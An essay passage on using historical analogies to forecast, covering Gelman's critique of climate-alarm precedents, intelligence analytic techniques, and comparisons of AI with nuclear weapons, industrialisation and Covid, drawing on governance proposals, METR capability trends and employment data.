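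A fixed rule can't correct a biased list of precedents. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the global warming alarm. They asked experts for earlier alarms about environmental catastrophe, screened the suggestions, coded 26 cases and used a rule to forecast the outcome. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the approach but disputed how they carried it out in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013).

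Gelman checked two cases he knew, radon (a radioactive gas that collects in homes) and the supposed cancer risk from electrical wiring. He doubted that either was comparable to a danger that could flood whole regions, because both risks were limited. Green and Armstrong had also coded the radon forecasts as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in homes saves lives. Most experts think it causes cancer, and Gelman put the number of cases in the United States at several thousand a year. His point about government action was less convincing because, as a commenter pointed out, he had misread "substantive" as "substantial". The same commenter still thought the radon coding was wrong, and another noticed that none of the 26 forecasts had been coded as accurate.

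The climate study had a weaker design than the original test, in which experts supplied precedents for disguised conflicts without knowing the outcomes. Green and Armstrong decided which cases to include and how to code them, and could see which conclusion each decision favoured. People who disagree about the present case should code the precedents separately, before anyone applies the rule.

### What intelligence agencies know about such methods

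Heuer later recommended structured analogies as one of dozens of step-by-step methods in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), the handbook he wrote with Randolph Pherson. American intelligence agencies adopted many such methods after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but did little to find out whether the methods work.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, reports on interviews from 2014 that identified no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected its analysis. The few earlier studies gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts. In another experiment, Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only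 among people with no professional background in intelligence. In RAND's own small sample, papers that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, which is useful but doesn't show that their conclusions were more accurate.

Heuer and Pherson defended the techniques by arguing that a method has "face validity" if it targets a known error in thinking and appears to prevent it. Sieck's experiments show that this is not enough. Writing down their reasons made people more confident in bad analogies, even though it seems like an obvious safeguard against careless ones.

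## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and pandemics

People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) often use precedents to fill in what nobody yet knows about it. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares seven precedents, including electricity, climate change and nuclear fission. It warns that none closely matches AI across the 50 or more features that matter for governing it. But a precedent only has to match AI on the features that affect the claim someone draws from it.

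### Nuclear weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on that scale for AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a guide. Their proposal assumes that an international agency could limit the spread of dangerous AI, as the IAEA has helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

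A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists many similarities between AI and nuclear technology. For example, both could cause a catastrophe, and both have peaceful and violent uses. These similarities are good reasons to want an agency like the IAEA for AI, but they don't show whether its inspectors could do their job. The IAEA's inspectors can do theirs largely because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has two rough counterparts to these materials: the advanced chips companies use to train and run their models, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

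| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Physical and radioactive | Physical but not radioactive | A computer file |
| Supply | Scarce | A few companies control it | Anyone with a copy can make more |
| Can inspectors track it? | Mostly | Partly | Hardly, once someone has published it |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which concentrate on chips. Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and add that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

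AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the critics' case against the nuclear analogy. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China despite American export controls, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The article's broadest objection is that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb.

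How much that objection matters depends on what the agency would do. Inspectors could not watch everyone who uses AI, but an agency that only counted the chips in the largest data centres would leave almost all users alone.

A stronger objection in the same article is that even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. An agency that stopped a country from training the best models might therefore achieve little, because the country could download slightly older ones that were good enough for its purposes.

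The article recommends other models for governing AI, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These precedents need the same scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market because manufacturers need its approval to sell it, but nobody needs approval to run an AI model they have already downloaded.

The remaining hypothesis is that inspectors could track the large concentrations of chips that companies use to train the most capable models. Governments could test this by setting up an undeclared data centre and seeing whether inspectors find it. They could also measure how long it takes someone using far fewer chips to match a leading model. If it takes only a few months, even perfect inspections would gain little time.

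Hatz replies to the critics that the nuclear comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it supplies concepts, warnings and bolder policy ideas. Each of these uses can follow or break Heuer's rule that comparisons should be used to suggest hypotheses and differences, not to draw conclusions.

Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", according to which no state would try to dominate the world through AI, because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. This is a legitimate hypothesis, but testing it would mean finding out whether states could detect and disable each other's projects. The success of nuclear deterrence doesn't show whether they could.

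The best-known warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. But Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, secrecy and American domestic politics. Because this is a single case with several possible causes, it doesn't show that such an AI treaty must fail, but it does give negotiators reason to ask how any AI treaty looks to the country that is behind. Warnings based on a difference between nuclear weapons and AI are safer, such as the warning that methods for tracking uranium won't work on software.

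The rule allows bolder ideas only as additions to the list of options. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and Hatz sees this as a reason to take equally ambitious AI proposals seriously, such as an international monopoly over computing power. But adding a proposal to the list is not evidence that it would work, and the nuclear proposals of that period failed. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how often its lessons are right.

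The precedent also has implications that AI companies find less welcome. The journalist Derek Thompson told Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the nuclear comparison clearly implies that private companies should not control the technology. Clark answered that Anthropic had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test what information about nuclear technology its models could provide, and that some things should belong only to governments. That is a good example of cooperation, but it doesn't explain why companies should own the most powerful models if those models are comparable to bombs.

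### The Industrial Revolution

Historians call the period when industrialising countries' economies pulled away from the rest the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will let today's leading countries pull away in the same way. The administration has an interest in the answer, since the report also promotes its programme for American dominance in AI.

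The main similarity is a large early lead. According to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, an expanded version of the analysis, the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. US private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though the Chinese state also spends heavily.

The technology itself has spread much further. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and even the lowest-ranked of them, Israel, had a best model only 11 months behind the American frontier. The United States produced 19% of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for about half of all AI use in 2024, but low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity.

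These figures are evidence against a repeat of the Great Divergence in which the inventing country leaves everyone else behind. Britain didn't quite do that in the Industrial Revolution either, since Belgium, Germany and the United States adopted its methods and grew rich too. The relevant similarity is that a country's gains depend on its ability to use the new technology. This leaves the hypothesis that countries with reliable power, internet access and skilled workers will pull away from countries without them, whoever builds the models.

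To test this, economists could compare countries that were growing at similar rates before AI but now use it to very different degrees. The best measure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Results would take years to appear. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

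The council is less careful about the size of the effect. It lists estimates that AI will raise GDP by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years, and argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest. In the first half of 2025, AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3%. But building data centres adds to GDP even if they turn out to be useless, whereas the low estimates are of the lasting benefit from using AI. The council notes in a footnote that the 1.3% comes before any productivity gains.

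Its nineteenth-century figures give some idea of how fast industrialisation was. American investment in railways rose from 0.2% of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854, doubling about every six and a half years. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from 43% in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015, halving about every 30 years.

AI's abilities are growing much faster than that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

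The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

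Railway investment and farm employment measure how fast an economy changed, so they are better compared with AI adoption than with time horizons, which measure what a machine can do in a test. The share of American firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from less than 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. By that measure, AI is spreading faster than railways did but far more slowly than its abilities are improving. The precedent therefore gives little guidance on how long the transition will take. It would give even less if AI came to do all human work, a possibility the council mostly leaves out of its analysis.

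The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, uses the Industrial Revolution to argue for a policy. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some commentators sided with the government by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that no government would let a private company dictate how the military used an atomic bomb.

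Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation. Industrialisation produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb, yet free societies banned or regulated the dangerous uses rather than taking control of every factory. Patel would do the same with AI by outlawing destructive acts such as cyberattacks, and would also restrict government surveillance.

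The similarity behind this argument is causal, because rules for a whole general-purpose technology burden thousands of harmless uses. The Spectator Australia makes the same point about electricity, which governments regulate through separate rules for houses and toasters rather than one economy-wide code.

But governments regulated more than uses. Patel's essay mentions the Defense Production Act of 1950, which was meant to keep American steel mills and munitions factories running during the Korean War. And if the atomic bomb counts as a product of industrialisation, it is a bad example for Patel, because governments control the material for making bombs as well as the use of bombs.

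The remaining hypothesis is that laws against harmful uses are enough when many people can build and use a technology. An analyst can test this by checking whether investigators can identify people who misuse AI and stop them before they do severe damage. If investigators usually act too late, the case for controlling chips or models becomes stronger. Patel says a single developer with an insurmountable lead would also undermine the argument, and agrees that such a developer should not be a private company.

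### Pandemics

Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI start-up, asked readers of *Something big is happening in AI* in February 2026 to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas. About three weeks later, Shumer writes, the entire world had changed. Shumer thought that AI had reached the same stage and that something much bigger than Covid was coming.

The comparison contains two claims, which need separate tests. One is that most people overlook fast growth until it is far advanced. The other is that their daily lives then change abruptly.

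Shumer says people overlook AI's progress because most of them use free versions, which are more than a year behind the best. Specialists can underestimate it too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts predicting in January that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. By March, Cotra considered the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

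The public had not overlooked AI as it had overlooked the virus. According to the White House analysis, about 40% of American workers were using generative AI at work and 45% of businesses were paying for it. People may still have underestimated how quickly it was improving. Researchers could find out by asking a representative sample each year which tasks the latest models can do and comparing the answers with test results.

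The analogy with Covid is weaker for the claim about daily life. Covid disrupted life within weeks because the virus spread without anyone's consent and governments closed schools and businesses to slow it. AI changes a workplace only after someone decides to use it and reorganises the work. Shumer allows for this delay, suggesting that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 but would take time to spread through the economy. He also cites predictions that office jobs will be transformed within one to five years.

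Chilson and Frazier (2026) reply to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*. They accept that AI can do complex work at record speed, but object that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that this fear puts pressure on legislators to restrict AI. They also point out that Shumer presents AI as something a few companies are doing to everyone, even though he also describes how anyone can use it to build an app.

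The complaint about fear is partly justified, because Shumer's comparison rests on rapid growth from a small base, not on deaths and lockdowns. Shumer was also writing for people outside the industry, and in the experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, precedents influenced the least informed people most, though still only a little. But a frightening comparison can still be accurate, and an employee whose company replaces a department with AI has no more choice than someone who catches a virus.

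By December 2026 there was much stronger evidence for rapid growth in AI capability than for abrupt change in daily life. Models could complete longer tasks than in February but still lagged behind people in work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful.

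Success in tests also overstates what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times those recorded by OpenAI and 41 times those recorded by Google.

The American job market has not had a shock like that of 2020, when unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April. Unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025 and 4.0% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026), but hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with about 160 million workers. Companies may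 also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

National figures could hide harm to particular groups. The Council of Economic Advisers cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service. It also cites studies that found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment. Employers can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, so the effect could take years to show up in total employment.

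Ten months is long enough to rule out a change as sudden as that of spring 2020, but too short to reject the predictions about jobs, whose five-year limit falls in early 2031. Before then, a useful test would compare entry-level hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in similar occupations where it can't. If the gap widened gradually, Shumer could be right about the scale of the change even though spring 2020 was the wrong precedent. The prediction about capability is harder to settle because Shumer never specified what an AI would have to do to count as capable of "massive disruption".
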